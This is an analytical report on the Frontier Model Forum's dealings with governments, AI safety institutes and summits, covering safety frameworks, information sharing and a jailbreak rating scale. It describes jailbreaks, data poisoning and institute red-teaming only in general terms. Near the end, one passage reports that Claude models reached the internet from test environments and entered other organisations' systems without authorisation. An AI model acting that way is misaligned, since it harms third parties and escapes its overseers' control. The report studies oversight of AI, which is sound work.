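# The Frontier Model Forum's relations with governments, AI safety institutes and summits

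## What is the Frontier Model Forum, and on what terms does it deal with governments?

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit organisation in which six AI developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) work together on the safety and security of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models and systems of their time. The companies fund and oversee the Forum. Since its launch in July 2023, it has attended international AI summits, joined an AI safety consortium run by the US government, and sent written advice to US agencies. The six companies also deal with governments separately, so a promise that all of them have made to a government is not necessarily a promise by the Forum.

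### Founders, members and money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, and their joint announcement of 26 July 2023 gave it four aims: safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge with policymakers and others, and supporting uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer (Anthropic, 2023). The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now omits the last aim and lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards development, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. The Forum focuses on severe dangers to the public, especially chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks.

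The Forum's work on best practices consists mainly of issue briefs and technical reports, which draw on workshops with specialists from member firms and elsewhere. It supports research through the AI Safety Fund, a pool of about $12 million that the founders and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. Information-sharing has gone furthest among the member firms, which signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's mandate also includes sharing information with governments, but only member firms signed the agreement.

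Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, when it described itself as the only industry-supported body devoted to the safety of frontier models. An applicant must show that it can build such models or deploy them at scale. The Forum's *Membership* also requires an applicant to acknowledge publicly that these models pose risks to public safety and society, to have a review process that can delay or suspend a release, and to promise at least three years of financial support. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The founders' original definition covered only models more capable than the best in existence. The Forum says it loosened the test to include more organisations that could contribute.

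Chris Meserole is the Forum's executive director, a post the founders first filled in October 2023. An operating board of company representatives oversees the Forum's work. Member firms fund it through fees, which are small by the industry's standards. The Forum reported operating revenue of $2 million for its 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025.

The founders also promised to set up an outside advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" within months of the launch. More than a year later, in the September 2024 version of its mission page, the Frontier Model Forum still described the board as planned, saying it would be a global group that included leaders from academia and civil society. By September 2026 the Forum had removed that sentence, and the only overseers it now describes on the page are the companies' own representatives.

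### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, five days before the Forum's launch, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: the Forum's four founders, Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. Under the second, each company undertook to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards and best practices in frontier AI safety. Companies could use it to set up technical working groups and to exchange information about new capabilities and emerging threats, including attempts to get round a model's safeguards. They would also "engage closely with governments", civil society and academia in this work "as appropriate".

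The companies had promised the White House that they would have a body of this kind, but a company could have kept that promise by joining another group. The four founders did not mention the commitments when they announced the Forum. The evidence for a connection is the dates and the similar wording. The founders' definition of a frontier model nearly matches the scope of the commitments, and their examples of society's greatest challenges match those in the eighth commitment word for word.

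In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Ee and O'Brien judged that the new Forum lent weight to the commitments, but noted that three of the seven signatories had not joined it. Amazon and Meta joined the following year, but Inflection never did. Ee and O'Brien also thought a White House endorsement of information-sharing might ease the companies' worry that agreeing on common practices with competitors could raise antitrust problems.

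Both sides treated the commitments as provisional. The White House called them a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

### A business association that does not lobby

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation under US tax law, a category that covers business leagues, chambers of commerce and trade associations. These organisations promote the common interests of a line of business and may lobby for them without losing their tax exemption. The Forum's rule against lobbying is therefore its own policy, which it could drop without changing its legal form.

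The Frontier Model Forum states on its mission page that it "does not engage in lobbying", but does not define lobbying there. In an August 2024 progress update, it wrote, "Our goal is to inform and educate, not to lobby." The main US federal statute on lobbying, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, does not count testimony to a congressional committee or comments answering an agency's published call for views as lobbying contacts. An organisation can therefore do both and truthfully report that it does not lobby in the statute's sense.

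### The government bodies and their new names

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, writes technical guidance that companies mostly follow by choice. It also houses the US government's centre for testing advanced AI, which began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). Its British counterpart, the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), dates from the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025.

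Britain was the first to rename its AI Safety Institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*.

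The American change came on 3 June 2025 and was more political. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced plans to turn US AISI into the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CIO Dive reported Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and his promise that such standards would no longer limit innovators. NIST (2025) confirmed that CAISI would stay within the agency and serve as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing and collaborative research on commercial AI.

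In the same period, the Forum changed the wording of its three aims from "frontier AI safety" in 2024 to "safety and security" by 2026. There is no evidence that the governments' choice of words caused this, and the Forum had worked on biological and cyber risks before either institute was renamed. With the change, the Forum's subject matter still fitted both institutes' stated purposes.

### Meetings, memberships and written advice

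The Forum's contacts with governments vary in how much they involve and how much outsiders can learn about them. Attending an official meeting involves the least. The Forum and each of its member firms took part in the Bletchley summit and the Seoul summit of May 2024. Attendance alone does not commit an organisation to anything, and a list of participants does not show what any of them contributed.

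In February 2024 the Forum began a continuing relationship with an official body by becoming a founding member of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a NIST-run group that had more than 200 members at its launch. The membership list published by NIST (2024) also has separate entries for Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so these companies do not take part only through the Forum.

Written advice leaves the best record, since anyone can compare it with what the agency later publishes. It usually begins with a request for information, a notice in which an agency asks the public for evidence before it acts. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* describes a typical case. CAISI asked developers, deployers and security researchers how to secure AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and gave them 60 days to reply. The Forum's reply, dated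 9 March 2026, is one of five public comments in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, which also records testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026.

Forum members sometimes make commitments to governments in their own names rather than through the Forum. In September 2026, after a roundtable with President Trump, a group of companies signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Four of these belong to the Forum, but Nvidia and xAI do not, and the Forum members Amazon and Microsoft are not listed. The Forum itself was not a party. The safety commitments made at Seoul were not Forum commitments either, since every Forum member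 signed them in its own name.

### Influence without lobbying

The objection that the Forum is a lobby dates from the day of its launch, when Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, an article for Fortune, called it possibly "the first true A.I. lobby." Confino asked Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School who has written a book on lobbying, about undue influence. Fagan said that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying, and that people who meet policymakers do so to advance a position for their supporters, who in a company's case are its shareholders. In his view, the companies' strength comes from knowing how a system was built and what went into it, and "regulators will always be behind." Google, Microsoft and OpenAI responded to Confino by pointing to their press release, and Anthropic did not respond.

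The board's composition gives the objection some support. Four of the six members listed in the annual report hold posts in policy or in global or public affairs: Anthropic's head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, Meta's director of AI policy and governance, and OpenAI's head of national security policy. People whose regular job is to put their employer's case to outsiders therefore help oversee the Forum's neutral-sounding technical work.

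Insofar as the Forum has replied, it says that it offers education. It argues that sharing what its members have learned about safety practices makes public debate better informed, and that its advice is useful because of the member firms' technical knowledge. Fagan would not dispute the second point, and expected lawmakers to treat the Forum "cautiously, but also take advantage of it."

But the no-lobbying rule answers a narrower criticism than Fagan's. A technical document can advance its sponsors' interests even if they never ask an official for anything. In May 2025, for instance, the Forum published a brief on biosafety thresholds, the points at which a model's biological capabilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Forum presents the core threshold as an emerging industry consensus. A regulator who adopted it would be adopting the companies' view of when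 their own extra duties begin. The threshold may well be sensible, and independent biologists can criticize it because the brief is public. But the brief is still a form of influence, and probably a more lasting one than a meeting about a bill.

Few named critics have criticized the Forum itself. Most of the recent criticism concerns self-regulation in general, and it increased in September 2026, when Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report that the new body would have no government oversight and would be modeled on FINRA, the self-regulator of US brokerage firms. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order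 failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Stan noted that Bill Gates had just called self-regulation insufficient for AI, and also listed Nick Clegg among the critics. In 2024, as Meta's president of global affairs, Clegg had welcomed Meta's entry into the Forum as a way of "identifying and sharing best practices" (quoted in MediaPost's *Meta And Amazon Join Frontier Model Forum For AI Safety*). The two positions are compatible if one thinks that companies should share practices but not regulate themselves. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, made a similar argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, saying that voluntary commitments are a start but that safety will need enforceable standards and independent oversight.

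Fagan placed the burden of preventing undue influence on policymakers, who alone can put a rule in place. That arrangement is reasonable only if governments have enough expertise of their own to tell good advice from self-serving advice, which is in doubt in the United States. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that some of those planning the new standards body believe CAISI may lack the resources for the increasingly complex tests that frontier models require.

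## What did the Forum do at the AI summits?

Governments have held four international AI summits since 2023, and the Forum took some part in the first three. There is little record of what it did at the meetings. It did more substantial work between summits, writing guidance for companies that had promised at the Seoul summit to publish plans for managing severe risks.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

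The first summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. Its purpose, according to the UK government's *Nations and AI experts convene for day one* (2023), was to "work towards a shared understanding of risks". *The Paris Summit*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank EPC, lists the results: a declaration by 28 countries (including the US and China), the first AI safety institutes, and plans for a scientific report on frontier AI.

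The UK government's attendee list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), puts the Forum in the same group as companies such as Palantir and Tencent, but puts the Partnership on AI, which technology companies also founded, under academia and civil society. The British government evidently saw the Forum as part of the industry.

On 25 October, a week before the summit, the Forum's four founders published *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. Meserole came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he had directed work on AI and emerging technology. The fund was to support independent researchers, mainly in developing new ways to test models for dangerous capabilities. The founders also released a short brief on red teaming, which they defined as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, outputs or infrastructural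 threats. They wanted researchers, governments and companies to start from the same definitions.

In this announcement, the founders presented the fund as an important part of keeping their White House commitment to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in the companies' systems. They did not mention the summit, so the timing is the only evidence that they wanted something to show there.

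The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund at first, with advice from a committee of outside experts, company experts and experienced grant-makers. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. This is a less comfortable arrangement, because an industry body now distributes money meant partly for independent tests of its own members' models. Even so, the fund has supported a test that companies' safety teams, regulators and academics can all use. According to the Forum's annual report, the grant went to the biosecurity group SecureBio for 322 questions on whether a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses.

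### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the UK hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, mostly online. They meant it to build on the Bletchley summit and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), by the law firm Freshfields, reports that ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, and that 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks.

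Amazon and Meta joined the Forum on 20 May 2024, the day before the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's participant list, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), again includes the Forum among the companies. On the opening day, the two host governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories were the Forum's six members, Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai.

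Each company undertook to publish a safety framework, also called a frontier AI framework: a plan for identifying severe risks from its models and deciding what to do at set thresholds. The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, asks a company to do four main things:

1. Assess the risks of a model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training.
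2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples.
3. Explain how it will keep risks within those thresholds, for example by changing how the model behaves or by protecting its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.
4. Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, if nothing can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

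Further paragraphs cover investment in these abilities, internal accountability and openness to outsiders. The deadline for publishing was the next summit, in France.

The text describes the commitments as voluntary, assigns no one to check them, and sets no penalty for breaking them. Each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and may later change its approach if it publicly explains why. The last paragraph requires a company to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess its risks and its adherence to its framework, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

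### Guidance for writing a framework

In August 2024 the Frontier Model Forum said it would develop and publish a shared understanding of what frameworks should contain. It did so in a brief, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, on 8 November 2024. The brief divides a framework into five parts: identifying risks, setting thresholds, assessing models against them, reducing risks, and governance inside the company. Footnotes match each part to the numbered paragraphs of the Seoul text. The Forum called the brief "a preliminary consensus among member firms" and acknowledged that other approaches might also satisfy the commitments.

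The brief is more specific than the Seoul text in some places. It lists the risks that every framework should cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks. It also suggests possible testing intervals, such as every twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in relevant capabilities.

In other places the brief is softer than the Seoul text. At Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot contain. Under the brief, they would take "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" until they have effective safeguards. Companies also promised at Seoul that they *will* develop internal accountability, while the brief says that a framework *may* list the measures for internal compliance, "to the extent feasible". I would not read much into the first difference, since the Forum also described the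 halting condition as a key requirement of the commitments, and a drafting guide could not release companies from what they had signed.

The Forum left dangers from increasingly autonomous AI off the list of required risks because it saw no broad consensus on them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, shows that a year later, by December 2025, five of the Forum's six members had their own frameworks covering one such danger, AI that automates AI research. Meta's framework covered only cyber, chemical and biological risks.

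The November brief also deferred the harder question of whether to define thresholds by what a model can do, by the computing power behind it, or by a numerical estimate of risk. The Forum published a brief on thresholds on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. That was probably too late to shape the frameworks due there, although member firms may well have known its contents in advance.

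### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the third meeting the AI Action Summit and widened it to innovation and economic opportunity. The summit ended with a joint statement that the US and the UK refused to sign. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes how far safety had fallen down the agenda. He attributes the change to governments' wish to speed up AI and adapt to new political realities after elections. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI, and US Vice President Vance told delegates, "I am not here to talk about AI safety". The companies' safety frameworks were due by then but received little attention at the summit, and participating organisations hastily arranged presentations of them in hotels around the city.

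The Forum held a public discussion of the frameworks in Paris. The programme entry, ENS's *Securing the Future of AI* (2025), scheduled it for 90 minutes on 11 February at the École normale supérieure, a university in the city. Ten panellists discussed the core components of a framework, then open questions about design, implementation and the alignment of global standards. In its annual report, the Forum calls this a side event and mentions no role in the main sessions.

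Ó hÉigeartaigh's account may be a little too bleak. *Voluntary AI Commitments at the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a notice from the European technology think tank interface, describes voluntary commitments as a key focus of the summit. It mentions a 10 February panel on progress on the Seoul promises, whose speakers included a Japanese vice-minister. But CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* also says that frontier risks were discussed in side events, while industry and investors looked for business.

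After Paris the Forum turned from what a framework should contain to how a company should carry it out. On 22 April 2025 it introduced a series of technical reports, observing that companies agreed on the broad structure of frameworks but still differed significantly in practice. It argued that common methods would let outsiders compare companies' assurances. The first report covered testing for dangerous capabilities, and reports on risk categories and thresholds, safeguards, and third-party assessments followed by August. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) was the first in the series to focus on a single area of risk.

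### Who kept the Seoul promise?

The two host governments do not appear to have published a count of the companies that met the deadline. The closest figure is in the March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which counted 12 published frameworks. The Forum listed 12 in April, including those of all six of its members. Two of the 12 came from Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original 16 signatories, so ten of those 16 had published a framework by then.

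The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter test than METR's count of documents and reached a harsher result. It checked whether companies had done everything they promised, and on 19 February it reported that most of the 16 had not, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI.

By the time of METR's March count, four companies had joined the original 16 signatories. In December 2025, METR still counted 12 frameworks from the 20 signatories, which seems to be the latest full count. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

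METR's December comparison also makes it possible to set the Forum's members against the other six companies that published:

| What the framework contains | Forum members (of 6) | Other companies (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 6 | 3 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 6 | 3 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 | 3 |
| Testing meant to draw out a model's full capabilities | 6 | 1 |
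| Timing or frequency of tests | 6 | 3 |

Amazon is the exception among the members, because METR found no conditions for halting development in Amazon's framework. The Forum can take little credit for its members' lead, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published frameworks before the November brief, which drew on them. The table also records only whether an element is present, so a weak threshold counts the same as a strict one.

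Supporters of the commitments see them as the start of a useful norm. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) counted them among the summits' early achievements, though it was written a week before the deadline. Freshfields thought it particularly significant that both Chinese and American companies had signed. Later events are better evidence for the supporters' view. In November 2024 the Forum could point to only a handful of published frameworks, and four months later there were 12. California has since gone further with Senate Bill 53, which, as METR notes, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

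Critics object that the companies wrote their own tests. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the scientific report prepared for Seoul, welcomed the commitments but told Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report that four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute test models before release, but three had yet to do so. Asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the British government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

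The supporters have the stronger case on publication, at least for the companies in the Forum, but the critics have the stronger case on substance. A company that sets its own threshold and judges whether its model has crossed it can also move the threshold later. Revision is normal in a young field, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's framework since February 2026. The Forum's guidance makes such documents easier to compare, but it reflects a consensus among the companies being assessed.

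### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit, which aimed to turn attention to AI's "demonstrable impact" and to inclusive growth. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the US think tank IAPS, notes that the final declaration did not mention frontier AI. Companies made new voluntary commitments on sharing data about how people use AI and on testing models in more languages. IAPS called these commitments a retreat from those made in Seoul, which it said had limited practical impact.

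The heads of Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind and OpenAI attended the New Delhi summit. There is no public record that the Forum did, and it lists no publication about the summit. The only visible link is a brief the Forum published five months later, on 7 July 2026. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* cites the New Delhi commitments in its introduction.

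As it had after Seoul, the Forum wrote guidance on part of a promise that companies had made to governments. The promise was a general one about languages, but the guidance covers only the severe risks that the Forum normally works on. Most safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language that its safety training barely covered. The Forum advises developers not to rely on machine translations of English tests. It recommends that native speakers who also know the relevant weapons or cyber field design the tests and grade the answers, though it concedes that such people are scarce.

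## How does the Forum work with the AI safety institutes and other agencies?

The Forum's clearest formal tie to a safety institute dates from February 2024, when it became a founding member of the Consortium. Since then it has given a talk at a NIST workshop. It has also built a channel through which AI companies warn one another of dangers and a scale for rating attacks on models' safeguards, both of which governments could use. The Forum has no models of its own for the institutes to test, so individual companies provide theirs under their own arrangements.

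### The Consortium

NIST set up the Consortium as part of its response to President Biden's executive order on AI. The group was to develop new methods and standards for measuring the safety of AI systems, with help from companies, researchers and civil society. In *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*, the Forum said it expected to engage with the other members and learn from them. It also looked forward to working under Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of US AISI, and Elham Tabassi, its chief technology officer.

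The Forum joined a very mixed group. NIST's first membership list includes Nvidia, the tractor maker Deere & Company, the New York Public Library and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation. It also includes the model testers METR and Apollo Research, and industry associations such as BSA | The Software Alliance. All six of the Forum's present members have their own entries, and Amazon and Meta were in the Consortium three months before they joined the Forum. This overlap makes the Forum's influence hard to isolate. If a Consortium document reflected the way Google tests its models, for example, the idea could have come from Google directly or through the Forum.

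In its August 2024 progress update, the Forum mentioned joining the Consortium but described no work it had done there. Its annual report for 2024–25 does not mention the Consortium or either safety institute. The omission suggests a modest role, since an organisation that had shaped a government standard would have good reason to publicise it. But this is weak evidence, because members of such groups often contribute by commenting on drafts, which annual reports rarely mention.

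### Britain's institute and the international network

There appears to be no public record of a joint project, agreement or publication by the Forum and UK AISI. In the August 2024 update, the Forum promised to support, "where and as appropriate", the network of safety institutes that governments had announced at Seoul, but did not explain what that support would involve.

The Forum's workshops on biological risk may have brought it into contact with the institutes. By August 2024 it had begun inviting biosecurity experts from universities, companies and government. It did not name the governments or agencies, so it is unclear whether British officials attended. In 2024 the Forum also took part in a hearing on AI safety held by the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president, and in a June meeting of the OECD's group on AI governance.

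### Who gives the institutes access to models?

UK AISI's best-documented work with industry is with individual companies. In September 2025, its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* described voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, in which CAISI also took part. The institutes look for ways around a model's safeguards, and the companies use the findings to repair those safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI in-depth access to their models, including tools and safeguard details that are not public. Knowing how a safeguard works lets testers target its weak points instead of finding them by trial and error, as an ordinary user would have to.

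This was part of a larger testing programme. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of government-led tests of leading models. The tests covered cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people.

An institute that wants to examine a particular model has to ask the company that built it, because the Forum cannot give this kind of access. The Forum can offer common methods and a place for six competing companies to agree on them, which may make test results easier to compare.

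The company can also refuse access. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote that companies grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. Tabassi had seen such arrangements from the government's side as a US AISI official. The three argued that an oversight body without guaranteed access can evaluate only what the companies let it see. Direct agreements give governments far more information about models than the Forum does, but they are just as voluntary.

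### What the companies tell one another

Apart from publishing guidance, the Forum's most developed activity is the exchange of sensitive information among its members. All the member firms had signed an information-sharing agreement by the time the Forum announced it on 28 March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to define the agreement's scope and establish legal protections. Competitors that exchange information can face antitrust problems and risk exposing trade secrets. Before the agreement, the Forum used simpler methods, such as helping to notify researchers at other member firms when Anthropic published several ways of getting past models' safeguards.

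The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. They include susceptibility to jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing safeguards, and to data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Companies may share what they know about the attackers and their methods.
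- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, or a model's capacity to act autonomously.

The last category includes autonomy, which the Forum had left off its November 2024 list of risks that safety frameworks must cover. Companies evidently found it easier to agree to discuss autonomy than to settle what each must do about it.

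The agreement also limits what a company may do with information it receives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief published on 12 May 2026, lists nine permitted uses, all connected with safety or security. For example, a company may use a competitor's warning to improve its tests or monitoring, or to create training examples that correct a known safety gap.

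The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also reported that the Forum had used the arrangement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose in biology or cyber security. In May the Forum added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document gives figures, or an example of a flaw that one company fixed after a warning from another. The Forum has good reason to keep details of an unrepaired flaw secret, but that reason does not apply to a count of warnings sent and acted on.

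### Do governments receive any of it?

The Forum's mandate has included governments since its launch, but as far as its public statements show, governments receive none of this information through the Forum. In March 2025 the Forum limited sharing to member firms. In February 2026 it planned to add other frontier AI companies first, and to build channels that included governments "as needed". In May it was still exploring what it could appropriately share with governments.

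None of the nine permitted uses is informing a public authority, although a company can presumably still tell a government about a flaw it found in its own model. The Forum acknowledges in the May brief that developers may voluntarily tell agencies about new capabilities or threats. A company that did so would be acting on its own behalf.

The Forum argues that information sharing depends heavily on trust, and that companies will withhold information if they fear a regulatory penalty, legal liability or a loss of competitive advantage. This worry is reasonable, but it does not fully explain why the Forum plans to include other companies before governments. Other companies that join the sharing would be competitors, while CAISI and UK AISI sell no models and are not regulators. A company might still fear that an institute would pass its information to an agency that could punish it. Governments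 could reduce that fear by legally protecting shared information, and the Forum asks in general terms for clearer protections of this kind.

A separate Forum brief from March 2025 proposed three levels of disclosure for the results of biological safety tests: public, shared only with trusted expert networks, and kept private by companies. A government institute would be an obvious candidate for the trusted networks, but the summary of the brief in the Forum's annual report does not mention governments.

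### The NIST workshop

On 14 May 2026, two days after publishing its brief on information sharing, the Forum presented the same ideas at a NIST workshop. NIST (2026) has published the slides. The Forum's main point was that people often confuse three different activities, which it distinguished as follows:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Continuously | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
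| Who takes part | Companies, researchers and governments | Companies, regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |

The Forum placed itself in the first column and said in the slides that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". Without that statement, officials might assume that a warning passed to the Forum had reached someone with a duty to act on it.

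The Forum still advised on how governments should design reporting rules. It recommended precise definitions of a reportable incident and deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. It also warned against rules under which joining a voluntary sharing scheme could trigger a duty to report, and against assuming that a duty to report gives anyone the capacity to respond. It added in the brief that companies subject to a rule should have a say in its definitions.

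Sound arguments support this advice. If every false alarm counts as an incident, officials may miss the serious ones. A company that must explain an incident within hours may get the explanation wrong. But precise definitions and longer deadlines can also reduce the companies' obligations, and a government may want to hear of a serious incident before anyone understands it. A rule could require a short notice at once and a full analysis later, an option the Forum does not discuss. This would inform officials early and still meet the Forum's concern about rushed reports.

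Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic publicly reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also made testing incidents public. Under the Forum's scheme, a similar near miss might fall below the threshold for mandatory reporting and belong in the voluntary channel, which so far reaches no government.

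### Rating jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Forum published *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, a tool that policymakers can see and use. It presents a method for judging how serious a jailbreak is when it unlocks a model's hacking abilities. Some jailbreaks produce answers of little practical value, while others could give an attacker dangerous capabilities. Without a common scale, two companies may rate the same jailbreak differently, or spend time on a minor problem while a serious one goes unfixed.

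An assessor scores a jailbreak on capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The first two concern what the jailbreak unlocks, and the other two concern how easily people could use it and find it. The framework then combines the scores into a tier. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to rank flaws in ordinary software. The comparison fits because both systems let people who did not discover a flaw decide how urgently to deal with it.

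It is not yet known whether the method works. The Forum plans to check whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether the ratings correspond to real differences in risk. Both checks matter because assessors could agree on a rating that has little to do with the risk. Outside experts can send comments until 21 December 2026, after which the Forum will review them with its members and publish an updated version.

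The announcement includes praise from executives at five of the six member firms, all except Meta. Three of the five sit on the Forum's board, so their approval shows that the companies support the method but is not independent evidence of its quality. Comments from government testers would be more informative, particularly UK AISI and CAISI, which have tried to bypass the safeguards of several companies' models.

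The Forum says it hopes to help policymakers, among others, but does not say that any government asked for the framework or contributed to it. It also does not mention the talks between Anthropic and the White House in June 2026. Those talks may have influenced the framework, but there is no good evidence that they did.

### The planned standards authority

In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would work on several of the same subjects as the Forum, including model testing and incident reporting. According to Stan, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, and a working group had already considered candidates for chief executive.

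All three companies helped found the Forum, but it is unclear whether the Forum has any part in the plan. One reason to create a new body is that the Forum publishes guidance its members may ignore, whereas the new body would certify auditors and so judge other organisations. Another is that a body limited to the Forum's members would leave out some important developers.

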